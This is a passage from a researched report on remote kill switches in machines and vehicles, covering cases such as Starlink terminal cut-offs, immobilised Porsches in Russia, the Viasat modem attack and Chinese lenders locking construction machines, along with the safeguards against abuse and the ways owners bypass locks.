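Some Japanese machine tools, including computer-controlled lathes and milling machines for cutting metal parts, stop working if their owner moves them without telling the maker. This is meant to keep the tools out of weapons programmes. King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer* explains that advanced tools, such as those that cut along five axes, could make parts for uranium centrifuges and ballistic missiles. A Japanese company therefore needs a licence from the trade ministry, METI, to export them.

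An export licence covers only the sale the ministry knows about. A dealer could buy a tool legally, then sell it to a client in Iran, and the maker could not prevent the resale. In December 2007 the American arm of Yamazaki Mazak, a large Japanese toolmaker, announced that the company had begun installing relocation detectors on all its new machines. The American arm's president, Brian Papke, admitted that some customers might be reluctant to buy these machines, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance* (2007).

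The lock works in four steps:

1. The maker records where the customer installs the machine.
2. A detector inside the machine responds if someone moves it. In the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), the industry warns that strong vibration can trigger it too.
3. The machine will not restart, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*.
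4. The owner registers the new site with the maker. If the maker is satisfied, it issues a password that releases the lock, a service described in Komatsu's *Request for registration of relocation and resale NTC machines*.

Because a motion detector needs no radio link, a smuggler can't defeat this lock by keeping the machine offline. But honest owners must also wait for a password after moving a lathe to a new building. An earthquake or a collision with a forklift could presumably lock a machine that hadn't been relocated.

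A motion detector shows that a machine has moved, but not where it has gone, so the maker has to judge the new site from what the owner reports. A smuggler might register a respectable address in one country, receive the password and type it into a machine in another. Satellite positioning could expose this. DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes GPS-based detectors on all the company's machines, intended to prevent military use after an unauthorised resale or a bankruptcy. But GPS signals are weak inside a factory, so a visit by the maker's engineer may be better evidence.

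The locks also do nothing when the maker itself breaks the rules. American Machinist's *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance* uses Mitutoyo, a Japanese maker of measuring instruments, to illustrate the danger of resale. In 2007 Mitutoyo was fined about $350,000 for export violations and banned from exporting certain products for three years, and four former executives received prison sentences. But Mitutoyo was the manufacturer, so it would have held the password to any such lock and could have exported the products anyway. The violation that King's College London analysed was also committed by a manufacturer.

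The makers' descriptions of the design don't show how many tools have reached Russia or China despite it. Finding a Japanese tool in an arms factory there would not prove that its lock had failed. The tool might predate the detectors. A company might have bought it under a valid licence for civilian work, then switched to making weapons without moving it. Or the buyer might have lied to get the maker to approve the site. Only a tool that somebody moved without approval and got running again would show that the lock could be beaten. An inspector would need the tool's serial number and the maker's records to tell whether that had happened.

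### Starlink in Myanmar and Ukraine

A Starlink terminal is a dish that connects its user to the internet through SpaceX's satellites. On 21 October 2025 Lauren Dreyer, a Starlink vice-president, announced that SpaceX had disabled over 2,500 terminals "in the vicinity of suspected 'scam centers'" in Myanmar. The country's scam compounds house large operations that defraud foreigners, and some hold trafficked workers. The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* notes that it was unclear when SpaceX had disabled the terminals.

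Starlink had no licence to operate in Myanmar, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers*, which quotes Ars Technica. Yet analysts had documented thousands of terminals at one compound, KK Park, before SpaceX announced that it had disabled 2,500 in the country. Myanmar's military seized only 30 when it raided KK Park the week of the announcement, according to an AFP report in eNCA's *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centres*.

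SpaceX was evidently serving these terminals until it decided to stop. A satellite network needs a terminal's approximate location to exchange signals with it, so the company probably knew roughly where they were. Outside pressure may have mattered more in its decision. A committee of the US Congress had begun investigating Starlink's role that month, and in November the Justice Department issued seizure warrants for terminals in the compounds. According to the Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability*, Starlink had "responded minimally" to such pressure.

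SpaceX could presumably have cut off every terminal in Myanmar instead of only those near suspected compounds. That would have been simpler and missed fewer scammers, but it would have disconnected people who relied on Starlink during the civil war. Choosing terminals by location spares most of those people, but it could still cut off a shop or a clinic next to a compound. It is not known whether this happened.

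In Ukraine, SpaceX could not cut off Russian forces by location alone, because both armies used Starlink at the front, often within a few kilometres of each other. SpaceX blocked the service inside Russia but left it on in much of occupied Ukraine, partly at Ukraine's request, according to *'Catastrophe' for Russia as forces lose Starlink access across front line*. Russian forces had also begun fitting terminals to drones. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches verification of Starlink terminals* (2026) quotes Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying these drones were hard to shoot down because they flew low, resisted jamming and had operators steering them in real time.

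SpaceX first set a speed limit for terminals in late January 2026. A terminal on a flying drone moves much faster than one on the ground, so the limit could stop drones without affecting most other users. On 5 February, SpaceX disconnected every terminal in Ukraine that was not on a list of approved devices, according to DroneXL (2026). Military users registered through DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield communication system, and others through the government's Diia service (Kolomychenko, 2026). Owners supplied their terminals' identification numbers (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Countering russian drones*).

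This made a terminal's access depend on who had registered it rather than where it was. DroneXL reported that Russian command had collapsed in several sectors. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cites a source in Ukraine's General Staff who described only worse communications and fewer attacks in some areas. Ukraine had an interest in announcing success, but pro-Russian bloggers also complained that terminals had gone down all along the front, and they had no reason to invent that. Kolomychenko thought the Russian army could replace Starlink, so the effect may have faded as the army found other equipment.

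Some legitimate users lost their connection too. One of the pro-Russian bloggers claimed that Ukrainian forces were having the same trouble, though nobody established how widespread it was. Businesses could not apply through the Diia website until 3 February, two days before the cut-off. *How to complete Starlink verification* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, answers an owner who had submitted a terminal's details the night before and still had no service. The list then covered only terminals submitted by the end of 3 February. The page also mentions queues at the government offices that took applications.

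The owner who registered too late was in much the same position as a USASF borrower whose promise to pay had not reached the system that disabled cars, but the remedy was easier. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says a blocked terminal works again once it is on the list, even after months in a warehouse. Nobody has to visit it or type in a code.

### Why a service is easier to withdraw

A stop command depends on the machine's own electronics, and whoever holds a stolen combine can work on those for months. SpaceX can cut off a Starlink terminal without relying on the terminal's electronics, because it can block service from its satellites and ground stations. A user who takes the terminal apart or rewrites its firmware still needs a network to carry the signal.

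A Starlink terminal is useless offline, so its user can't avoid the block by disconnecting it. The obvious way around the block is to obtain a terminal that SpaceX will serve, perhaps by having someone in Ukraine register it under a false pretext. Preventing that depends on identity checks rather than electronics. Deye's inverters are more like the combine. They need only sunlight and wiring to run, and the internet connection just adds monitoring, which may be why inverters without one kept running.

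### The immobilised Porsches

In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsche owners in Russia found that their cars would not start. The best-supported explanation is that a factory-fitted alarm lost its connection and locked the cars automatically.

Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, said requests for help rose sharply on Friday 28 November. It reported that the cars had lost the link to their alarm modules and that any Porsche model could lock itself. The module, called the Vehicle Tracking System, uses satellite positioning and the mobile phone network to protect the car from theft. According to Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert*, the module treated the loss of reception as jamming by a thief and triggered the engine immobilizer.

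A Rolf representative also told the Russian news site RBC that somebody might have disabled the cars deliberately. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) found no evidence for this. Porsche's comment, reproduced in Briefly's *Porsche panic in Russia as cars mysteriously bricked*, describes its protection against cyberattacks in general terms and doesn't establish what caused the failures.

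A failure is the simpler explanation because it needs no attacker. If the module locks the car whenever it loses its signal for long enough, an outage would produce what the owners saw. A hostile command would presumably have disabled most of the Porsches it could reach, but reports put the number affected in the hundreds. Local jamming is a poor explanation for cars in Moscow and Krasnodar, more than 1,000 kilometres apart, failing within days of each other, so the fault probably lay in something the cars shared, such as the tracking service or its network.

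Even if nobody sent a command to lock the cars, somebody may have deliberately ended the tracking service in Russia, with or without knowing that this would lock them. The alarm module's log would not show why the signal had stopped, so investigators would need the records of whoever ran the service.

The alarm is meant to stop thieves, but nobody had stolen these cars, so it was wrong to disable any of them. Some cars' engines reportedly shut off shortly after starting. UNITED24 Media's *Porsche cars in Russia turn into bricks after massive satellite security outage* reports that technicians could restart the module by hand, but had to take the unit apart to do so. Some owners got their cars running by rebooting or disabling the module.

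### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that the Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could disable the world's most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan (carried by the South China Morning Post as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). Nobody has used this ability. The evidence for it comes from anonymous sources, who said ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines. ASML declined to comment when TNW (2024) asked.

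The machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML makes them, and each is about the size of a city bus and costs more than €200 million. According to the sources in the Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*, ASML could force a shutdown as part of the regular servicing and updates the machines need.

If China invaded Taiwan, it could seize ASML machines that the Netherlands bans from sale to China. ASML could easily prove where the machines were, because they would not have moved. Deciding when to disable them would be harder. An invader might cut Taiwan's communications early, and a stop command sent after that would not reach the machines. But if ASML sent the command during a crisis that ended without an invasion, it would halt production of chips that much of the world depends on.

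Even if the command failed, an occupier would have to run the machines without ASML's engineers, spare parts and updates, and the machines would probably stop eventually. Whether ASML needs a switch depends heavily on how long that would take, and the published reports don't include an estimate.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Trigger | Evidence of location | Share stopped | Harm to legitimate users |
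|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deye inverters | Failed authorisation check | Unclear, possibly sales records | Unknown; Deye said "a few" | Buyers lost power, one reportedly for 16 days |
| Machine tools | Movement or strong vibration | Motion or GPS detector, then the owner's registration | Unknown | Delay after an honest move |
| Starlink, Myanmar | SpaceX's decision | Position known to the network | More than 2,500 terminals; total unknown | Unknown |
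| Starlink, Ukraine | Terminal not on approved list | Terminal in Ukraine; registration decided access | All unregistered terminals, by design | Late registrants lost service |
| Porsche, Russia | Probably loss of signal | None needed | Hundreds of cars; total unknown | All known victims were legitimate owners |
| ASML and TSMC | An invasion (never used) | Machines stay in known factories | None so far | None so far |

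Without total counts of the terminals, it is hard to tell how many were missed. The 2,500 that SpaceX disabled might have been nearly all of those in the compounds or fewer than half. In Ukraine, close to 100% of unregistered terminals were disabled, but that figure excludes any that Russian forces had managed to register.

Some sellers also had little evidence of which country a machine was in. SpaceX could locate a terminal because its network needed the terminal's position to serve it, while a toolmaker whose machines lack GPS has to rely on a motion detector and the owner's word. A seller of AI chips would have the same problem as the toolmaker, so some proposals include location verification, a way of checking where a chip is.

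Legitimate users fared worst when a machine stopped by default and the person who could release it was slow to answer. Ukraine's list also blocked people by default, but they could get back online by registering. The reader in Costa Rica had to wait for a Deye employee who, according to the comment, replied that he was on a business trip.

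## Who else can use the switch, and has it been abused?

In 1990 a software supplier halted two Revlon warehouses during a payment dispute. In 2010, according to the police, a dismissed employee of a Texas car dealership disabled more than 100 customers' cars. In 2022 attackers made tens of thousands of satellite modems unusable. A government might also force a manufacturer to stop machines abroad. Norwegian tests in 2025 found a possible way to stop Chinese-made buses remotely, but there are no reports of anyone using it.

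### Revlon's warehouses

Logisticon, a small Californian company, supplied stock-control software to the cosmetics company Revlon for its warehouses in Phoenix, Arizona, and Edison, New Jersey. Revlon said the software had never worked properly. On 9 October 1990, Revlon said that it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would pay nothing more until Logisticon fixed the bugs.

A week later, early on 16 October, Logisticon connected to Revlon's computers by phone and disabled all its software there, according to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990). Logisticon's president, Donald Gallagher, then faxed Revlon, calling the shutdown "the only leverage available". He offered to restore the software within hours of an agreement about the money.

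Revlon said both warehouses stopped for three days and it sent hundreds of workers home. It valued the goods it could not ship at up to $60 million, more than 300 times the disputed bill of $180,000, according to Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick*. These sales were mostly delayed rather than lost, since Revlon had two other distribution centres and expected no shortages in shops.

Logisticon restored the software on 19 October, under what Gallagher called some pressure. Revlon sued, accusing Logisticon of extortion. In its court reply, Logisticon still complained that Revlon was refusing to pay, so the shutdown doesn't seem to have made Revlon pay. The lawsuit was pending when The Seattle Times reported on it, with a hearing due on 15 November.

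The shutdown put the same pressure on Revlon whether Logisticon was owed the $180,000 or Revlon was right that the software was defective. The more a customer needs a machine, the more it will pay to get it running again, so a seller with a weak claim can still have a strong bargaining position. A customer without two spare warehouses might have paid a bill it thought was wrong.

### The Austin dealership

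Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, fitted customers' cars with devices that could block the starter and sound the horn. In March 2010 the police arrested a 20-year-old man who had recently lost his job there. Carlton (2010), in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, reported that the man had used a former colleague's password to block starters and set off horns in more than 100 cars. Some owners had to pay for tow trucks, and some missed work and lost wages.

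A former employee of a car dealership used somebody else's password to disable customers' cars remotely. The dealership had closed his own account when he left. *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a Wired report that he first searched for particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device and started working through it in alphabetical order. One salesroom login was evidently enough to stop any of those cars, and he reached about 9% of them.

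The dealership didn't recognise the sabotage at first. From mid-February, staff noticed strange changes in their records, including one that listed the dead rapper Tupac Shakur as the buyer of a car. When customers began calling about cars that wouldn't start, the dealership blamed mechanical problems. Staff later found that someone had also ordered $130,000 of parts and equipment from the company that made the devices. The disabling ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010). The police traced the activity to the man's computer and arrested him on 17 March, about a month after the first odd entries. The dealership must have recognised the sabotage during that month, but the date isn't public.

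This is the clearest known case of an insider abusing a starter interrupter, and it was small compared with the 7,500 times that USASF disabled borrowers' cars by mistake. But a malicious insider can choose whom to strand and when, and nobody inside the company expects the command to be false.

### Tens of thousands of modems in one morning

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled modems that connected homes and businesses to the internet through Viasat's KA-SAT satellite. The victims included several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The UK, the EU and the US attributed the attack to Russia, as BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency* notes.

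Viasat's *KA-SAT network cyber attack overview* says that the attackers entered through a badly configured remote-access system. From there they reached the part of the network that operators use to manage modems, and sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to join the network. Most of the affected modems went offline within about 45 minutes.

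Aerospace America traces most public knowledge of the attack to Viasat's account, a study from Johns Hopkins University and one researcher's examination of an attacked modem. All three agree on how the attackers got in, but exactly how they erased the data is less certain. The security firm SentinelOne analysed a program designed to wipe modems and reported that Viasat considered it consistent with the attack.

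Viasat's attackers used ordinary tools for running a network and did not need a purpose-built kill switch. A company that can change its products' software or settings in bulk can therefore stop all of them, even if it truthfully says they have no kill switch.

The attack took less than a morning. It did not physically damage the modems, and a factory reset could restore them. Some modems received working updates by radio, but those that couldn't join the network couldn't be repaired that way, so Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 replacements to customers through its distributors.

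The attackers affected only one section of the KA-SAT network, which a Eutelsat subsidiary ran for Viasat. Government customers on the same satellite and users of Viasat's other networks kept their service.

### What researchers have shown about tractors and car alarms

Security researchers have broken into John Deere's online systems and, separately, into the computer display used in its tractors. They have not publicly shown that an outsider can remotely stop a tractor.

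The best-known work is by a researcher who uses the name Sick Codes. In *Q & A*, Jarvis interviewed him after he demonstrated his attack on a Deere display at the DEF CON security conference in August 2022. He had bought a display on eBay for about $7,000, bypassed the dealer-only access check and altered the software to run the video game Doom. This took many attempts and required removing a memory chip from the circuit board. He said of the attack, "It's not remote." Deere replied that anyone with unlimited time and physical access could eventually interfere with a device, and that no customer's equipment had been at risk.

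The demonstration is still relevant to the consequences of a remote attack, because Deere uses the same display across many kinds of machine, and a flaw found in one could affect many others. The year before, Sick Codes and several colleagues had also broken into Deere's online systems and obtained customer data and sign-in credentials. That attack was remote, but an attacker would still have needed a way to get from those systems to the tractors' engines.

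Sick Codes told Jarvis that if he had an unfixed remote flaw, he would not have presented it at a conference, so the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that tractors are safe. Kyle Wiens, who runs the repair company iFixit and campaigns for the right to repair, argues in Tech Brew's *As John Deere digitizes, some experts worry about cyber risks* that an attacker could ruin American agriculture by running tractor engines until they burned out. That is his opinion of what might be possible, and he has a stake in the argument about who should control Deere's software. Deere had set up a scheme that pays outsiders to report security flaws, but declined to say how many reports it had handled.

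Car dealers have also left vulnerable equipment in vehicles. Hughes (2026), in *Aftermarket Anti-Theft Device Owners Don't Know How Vulnerable They Are To Hacking*, describes a security system that used-car dealerships often install. It can sit dormant in a car, giving the owner no protection, while hackers can still activate it to try to get in. This is a security weakness, but it is not evidence that anyone has stopped cars remotely. It suggests that sellers should remove, or at least disconnect, the devices they install once nobody is using them.

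### Could a government order a bus to stop?

In the cases so far, the abuser had neither the customer's consent nor any authority over the manufacturer. A government, however, can order a company under its jurisdiction to use access the company already has, in which case the company's good intentions offer little protection.

This worry led Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, to test two electric buses in 2025. It put a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL in a disused mine, where no outside signals could reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could send software updates to its bus over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, and that this link gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Yutong could therefore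 "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates remotely.

Ruter did not report that Yutong, or anyone else, had stopped a bus. The operator Movia said Danish authorities knew of no such case either, according to Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025). Movia added that the problem applied to any vehicle with similar electronics, and that neither the supplier nor a hacker could take control of the bus. Even if no one can steer a bus remotely, it might still be possible to stop it remotely.

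Yutong rejects the finding. It says that remote control is technically impossible, that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the vehicle's controls, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. This account is hard to reconcile with Ruter's description of access to the power supply. Yutong may be describing its policy, while Ruter describes what the connections would permit. Someone could check by sending a test bus an unapproved update to see whether the bus rejects it.

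The consultancy EY assessed bus makers for Movia in 2026 and found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as riskier than others. However, EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* points out that EY used questionnaires and documents and didn't test any buses. Britain's Transport Secretary told Parliament that the roughly 600 Yutong buses in England get their updates in workshops, not remotely, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). This protects the buses if they can't accept remote updates. If they can, and Yutong's practice is just not to send any, a government order could quickly change that practice.

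During the tests, experts also found flaws that gave outsiders a way in. The flaws were in an update platform run by another Chinese company, whose customers include Yutong, and that company has since fixed them. An operator that trusts the maker of its buses may therefore also be trusting a software supplier it has never heard of.

Operators have responded by trying to control the link themselves. Ruter said it was building firewalls, delaying updates so it could inspect them before they reached a bus, and tightening its purchasing rules. The Yutong bus's simple design helped, because its critical systems have only one connection to the outside world. Ruter expects future buses to be more integrated and harder to isolate. Hemmer-Hansen (2026) reports in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* that Movia also plans to tighten security.

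Norway's government is more concerned about how many buses come from the same country. *Regjeringen vurderer maksgrense for kinesiske busser* (Solberg, 2026) reports that, without new measures, about 60% of Norway's buses could come from countries with which it has no security cooperation by 2033. In August 2026 the government proposed guidance for public buyers and a security exception to the rule that new buses must be emission-free. The consultation ran until 19 November. The transport minister said that buses matter for both military and civilian needs in a war (*Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet*, Teknisk Ukeblad, 2026). Limiting any one country's share would reduce the number of buses that a single order could stop, though each bus would remain just as vulnerable.

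In Oslo, 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses were made in China, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*. Losing all of them would remove more than a fifth of the fleet, which would badly disrupt service on an ordinary weekday and could be much worse during an evacuation.

### Why one central switch is more dangerous

An invented example shows what changes when a single organisation holds the switch. Suppose there are one million tractors. In one arrangement, 1,000 dealers can each stop only the 1,000 tractors they sold, and each dealer has a 1% chance of a break-in every year. On average, ten dealers a year suffer one, which exposes

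1,000 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 10,000 tractors

In the other arrangement, only the manufacturer can stop the tractors, and it also has a 1% chance of a break-in. The yearly average is the same:

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 tractors

Break-ins at dealers happen every year and each is small, whereas a break-in at the manufacturer happens in only one year in a hundred but lets the attacker stop every tractor in the country.

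Stopping a million tractors at once would probably do far more harm than stopping the same number in small batches over a century. A farmer whose combine fails can usually borrow or hire another, unless everyone else's has failed too. Technicians and spare parts would run short at the same time. A central switch is also a more valuable target, so it attracts attackers with more money and patience than a laid-off car salesman. Nvidia makes a related objection to kill switches in AI chips.

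The best argument for centralising is that the manufacturer can afford better security than a small dealership. If its chance of a break-in were 0.1%, the average would fall to 1,000 tractors a year, a tenth of the figure for the dealers, but the worst case would be unchanged. Splitting the manufacturer's system into sections with separate credentials would reduce the worst case too, as the separation between Viasat's networks did, as long as no administrator's account opens every section.

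### Which safeguards would have helped?

Requiring two people to approve each command would probably have stopped the Austin intruder, who had one colleague's password and would have needed another's. It would not have protected Revlon, because Logisticon's president supported the shutdown and could have found a second employee to approve it. The rule can protect against a seller or a government only if at least one approver is outside their control. OnStar comes close to this with stolen cars, since it waits for the police before acting.

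To stop an attacker who has broken into the systems behind the website, the machine itself would have to check both approvals, for example by verifying two digital signatures made with keys that different organisations keep. If only the website checks the approvals and then sends the machine an ordinary command, the attacker can send the same command without them. The Viasat attackers worked from inside the management network, where a rule on a login page would not have stopped them.

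A rate limit caps how many machines anyone can stop in a given time. The most an attacker can do is

machines stopped = limit per day × days until someone notices

A limit of five cars a day would not have helped much in Austin if the intruder had reached it every day for 30 days, because the total would have been 150. If the dealership had investigated the first complaints and reset its passwords within three days, the same limit would have held the total to 15. A limit of 100 modems an hour would have helped Viasat more, because the attackers could have disabled only about 75 in the 45 minutes when most of the damage occurred.

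Rate limits get in the way when a seller has good reason to stop many machines quickly. Under a strict limit, SpaceX could not have disconnected every unregistered terminal in Ukraine on one day. An exception for emergencies would solve this, but an attacker would try to use it. A limit on commands also doesn't protect machines that stop when their authorisation expires, because an attacker can stop them without sending a command by disabling the server that renews the authorisation. A longer authorisation gives the operator more time to repair the server.

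A delay before a shutdown gives the person affected a chance to object. If Logisticon had owed Revlon two weeks' notice, Revlon could have asked a judge to intervene, or at least gone back to counting stock by hand in an orderly way. Two weeks' delay is useless for a stolen car, so a sensible delay depends on why the seller wants to stop the machine. Ruter also creates a delay by holding updates back for inspection. How well this works depends on how well Ruter understands the software, and a harmful change could be a few lines in a large update.

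Logs led the police to the suspect in Austin, and the risk of being identified may deter an employee. But logs don't help a driver who is already stranded, and the risk of being identified may not deter a foreign government. The Austin intruder also vandalised customers' records. A log is much better evidence if the people who can send commands can't edit it and someone outside the company has a copy.

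The last protection is a local override, which lets the person with the machine keep it running or restart it. Ruter can disconnect a Yutong bus from the internet by removing its SIM card (Bus-News, *Norway*). This blocks future commands but does not undo earlier ones, so a driver who removes the card after a command has stopped the bus may still be stuck. Removing the card also ends remote diagnostics and updates, including security fixes. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argue in *ITS Norway mener* that adding or removing a SIM card does not solve the security problem.

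An override that restarts a stopped machine would protect customers better. It would have let the drivers in Austin restart their cars, and an override kept in Revlon's warehouses would have left Logisticon with no leverage. It can still work when the seller is the abuser or is acting under orders, as can an approver outside the seller's control, but with an override the customer doesn't have to wait for anyone else. But a thief or a borrower in default could also use it, unless it requires something that only the rightful owner has.

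## How do owners get around remote disabling?

Owners can cut a machine off from its network, remove or bypass the part that disables it, or change its software. If none of that works, they can strip the machine for parts, replace it with one the seller can't disable, or fight the seller in court or in public. The best-documented example comes from China, where manufacturers lock construction machines when buyers fall behind on instalments. A court there imprisoned a man for unlocking five concrete-pump trucks. Nobody appears to have published a reliable figure for how often owners bypass a lock.

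### What each response defeats, and what it costs

| Response | Against a stop command | Against an expiring authorisation | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block communications | Works only before the command arrives | Fails, because the permission runs out | Updates, remote diagnosis, tracking after a theft |
| Remove or bypass the part that stops the machine | Works if the machine runs without it | Works if the machine runs without it | Often the warranty and some resale value |
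| Change the software | Works | Works if the change removes the expiry check | Official updates, and often the warranty |
| Strip the machine for parts | Recovers some value | Recovers some value | The working machine |
| Buy a machine without the function | Works for the next machine | Works for the next machine | Possibly cheap credit and newer features |
| Go to court, the police or the press | Can make the seller lift the lock | Can make the seller renew permission | Time and legal costs |

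Blocking a machine's communications is usually the easiest way around remote disabling, but the least reliable. It doesn't help if the machine shuts down when its authorisation expires, and it can't undo a stop command that has already arrived. A GPS jammer hides the machine's position but doesn't block commands sent over the mobile phone network.

A car with a starter interrupter works normally once someone has properly removed the device. A lock is harder to bypass when it is inside a control unit that the machine needs to run. Some of the Porsche owners in Russia got around the lock on their cars by disabling the alarm module.

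The equipment that locks a machine often has uses that benefit the owner. SANY, a large Chinese maker of construction machinery, says its engineers use the sensor and controller on each machine to diagnose faults remotely and find the nearest replacement part. The same equipment can lock the machine if the customer defaults, so an owner who removes it to avoid the lock also loses the faster repairs.

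Owners can change the software without replacing the hardware, but the next official update may restore the lock. To prevent this, they have to refuse updates, including those that fix faults. If the machine stays connected, the maker can also detect the tampering, as Tesla did when it found unauthorised devices in its customers' cars.

An owner who can't unlock a disabled machine can still strip it for parts the lock doesn't affect, such as tyres and axles. Owners who can afford another machine can avoid the problem by buying one without remote disabling, but a contractor who needs credit may find that every lender requires a lock.

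Owners can complain to the authorities without any technical skill, but their case is much weaker if they have simply missed a payment on a lawful loan. Xinmin Evening News (2021) describes a Shanghai man named Wu who agreed to borrow 400 yuan through an app. The lender kept 200 as advance interest, demanded 400 three days later and charged 100 yuan for each day he was late. When Wu missed the deadline, the lender locked his phone. Restarting it did not help, and the lock prevented a factory reset. Wu went to the police, who broke up the illegal lending operation and caught 13 suspects.

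### Why Chinese manufacturers locked construction machines

In 2012, as construction slowed, the trade magazine PMV cited reports that the Chinese makers SANY and Zoomlion were asking for deposits of only 10–20% on their expensive machines. A contractor with no work could quickly fall behind on payments, and one who had paid only a tenth of the price had little money to lose by defaulting. A contractor can also move an excavator to another province before anyone comes to repossess it.

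Other makers used locks too. FairTradeMachinery's *Fault Codes:XCMG General E0010* defines one code on machines made by XCMG, another Chinese company, as a "level 1" GPS lock, which suggests that XCMG had more than one level of lock.

Manufacturers still have a financial reason to lock machines. S&P Global China Ratings (2024) found that Zoomlion and SANY had improved their position since the last downturn, but that other manufacturers still depended heavily on credit sales. Repurchase guarantees had reached a new high across the industry. Under these guarantees, a manufacturer promises to buy a machine back if the customer defaults, so it can lose money even when a bank made the loan.

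### Guiding Case 103

Zoomlion fitted trucks it sold on credit with a GPS terminal and a controller linked to a monitoring centre. Under its contracts, Zoomlion remained the legal owner until the buyer had paid in full, and it could lock the truck if the buyer broke the terms. A locked truck would still start and drive, but it couldn't pump concrete.

In May 2014 Xu Qiang unlocked five of these trucks. *破坏计算机信息系统罪罪量要素的界定* (于 and 宋, 2023), a law article on the offence of damaging a computer information system, describes the case. Zhong had learned that Zoomlion was about to lock a truck and asked an acquaintance to find someone who could unlock it. The request reached Gong, who phoned Xu. Over two days Xu unlocked Zhong's truck and three more that Gong managed for a brother-in-law, who had bought them on instalments. Gong paid Xu 30,000 yuan. Another buyer, Zhang, had fallen behind on payments,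 and Zoomlion had already locked the truck, which left Zhang unable to work. Zhang paid Xu 15,000 yuan to unlock it.

Xu combined several of the responses in the table. The published case mentions a GPS jammer, while the expert evidence describes removing the GPS terminal and modifying the control program. After those changes, Zoomlion could no longer monitor the trucks or lock them remotely. Removing the terminal could have protected Zhong's truck, which had not yet received a lock command. Zhang's truck was already locked, so it presumably needed the change to its program.

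A court in Changsha, where Zoomlion has its headquarters, convicted Xu of damaging a computer information system. It sentenced him to two and a half years in prison and confiscated the 45,000 yuan. The Changsha Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment in 2016, and in 2018 the Supreme People's Court published it as Guiding Case 103, which lower courts are expected to consult in similar cases.

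The main legal question was whether a network for monitoring trucks counted as a computer information system. The courts held that it did, because Chinese rules define the term broadly enough to cover communications and automatic control equipment that processes data. Zoomlion's network collected data from the trucks, sent it to the company and controlled the machines. Xu had stopped it from doing this. It was no defence that the trucks worked better after his visit, because the system he damaged was Zoomlion's.

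### Was the offence serious enough?

Yu and Song do not dispute that Xu interfered with the system, but they object to one of the measures of how serious such an offence is. Chinese law punishes damage to a computer system only if the consequences are serious. One measure is the number of systems affected, with a threshold of ten, and Xu unlocked only four trucks in one episode and one in the other. Another is the offender's earnings, where 25,000 yuan is enough for the aggravated form of the offence, and Gong's payment alone exceeded that.

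Yu and Song argue that earnings are a poor measure because they depend on the bargain, and even on how well the two sides know each other. Xu, for example, charged Gong an average of 7,500 yuan a truck and Zhang twice as much. If someone had done the same work free for a friend, prosecutors would have had to rely on another test, such as economic losses of at least 10,000 yuan. I find this criticism of the earnings threshold persuasive, though a buyer who stops paying for a pump truck could easily cause a loss of that size.

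Courts have also applied the offence to people who were not helping anyone avoid a debt. Lawtee Blog's *Why Repairing an Electric Vehicle Became a Crime* describes two brothers with a repair shop in Shanghai. A customer came to them because the manufacturer's repair was expensive and slow. His electric car's battery system had automatically locked its power output after an accident. The brothers changed the software data to unlock it, then did the same for a customer they had found online. They earned 5,000 yuan in total, and the Jiading District Court convicted both.

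The manufacturer had not disabled these cars remotely, and it had a better reason for the lock than an unpaid bill, since a damaged battery can be dangerous. But the case shows that it can be illegal for a repairer to unlock a machine even when the owner has paid for it in full.

### How common is unlocking?

Xu's case is good evidence that people sold unlocking as a service, because Zhong found him through two intermediaries and he was willing to visit several trucks in a row. The case doesn't show how many other people did this work or what share of financed machines they unlocked.

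Court records don't provide a rate either. 于 and 宋 found 271 first-instance judgments for the whole offence between 2019 and October 2023. They group most of the conduct into a few common types, including deleting an employer's data, overloading websites and falsifying pollution readings. Unlocking financed machinery is not one of these types, so it may have made up only a small part of the prosecutions. But a buyer who quietly hires an unlocker and then catches up on the payments is unlikely to end up in court.

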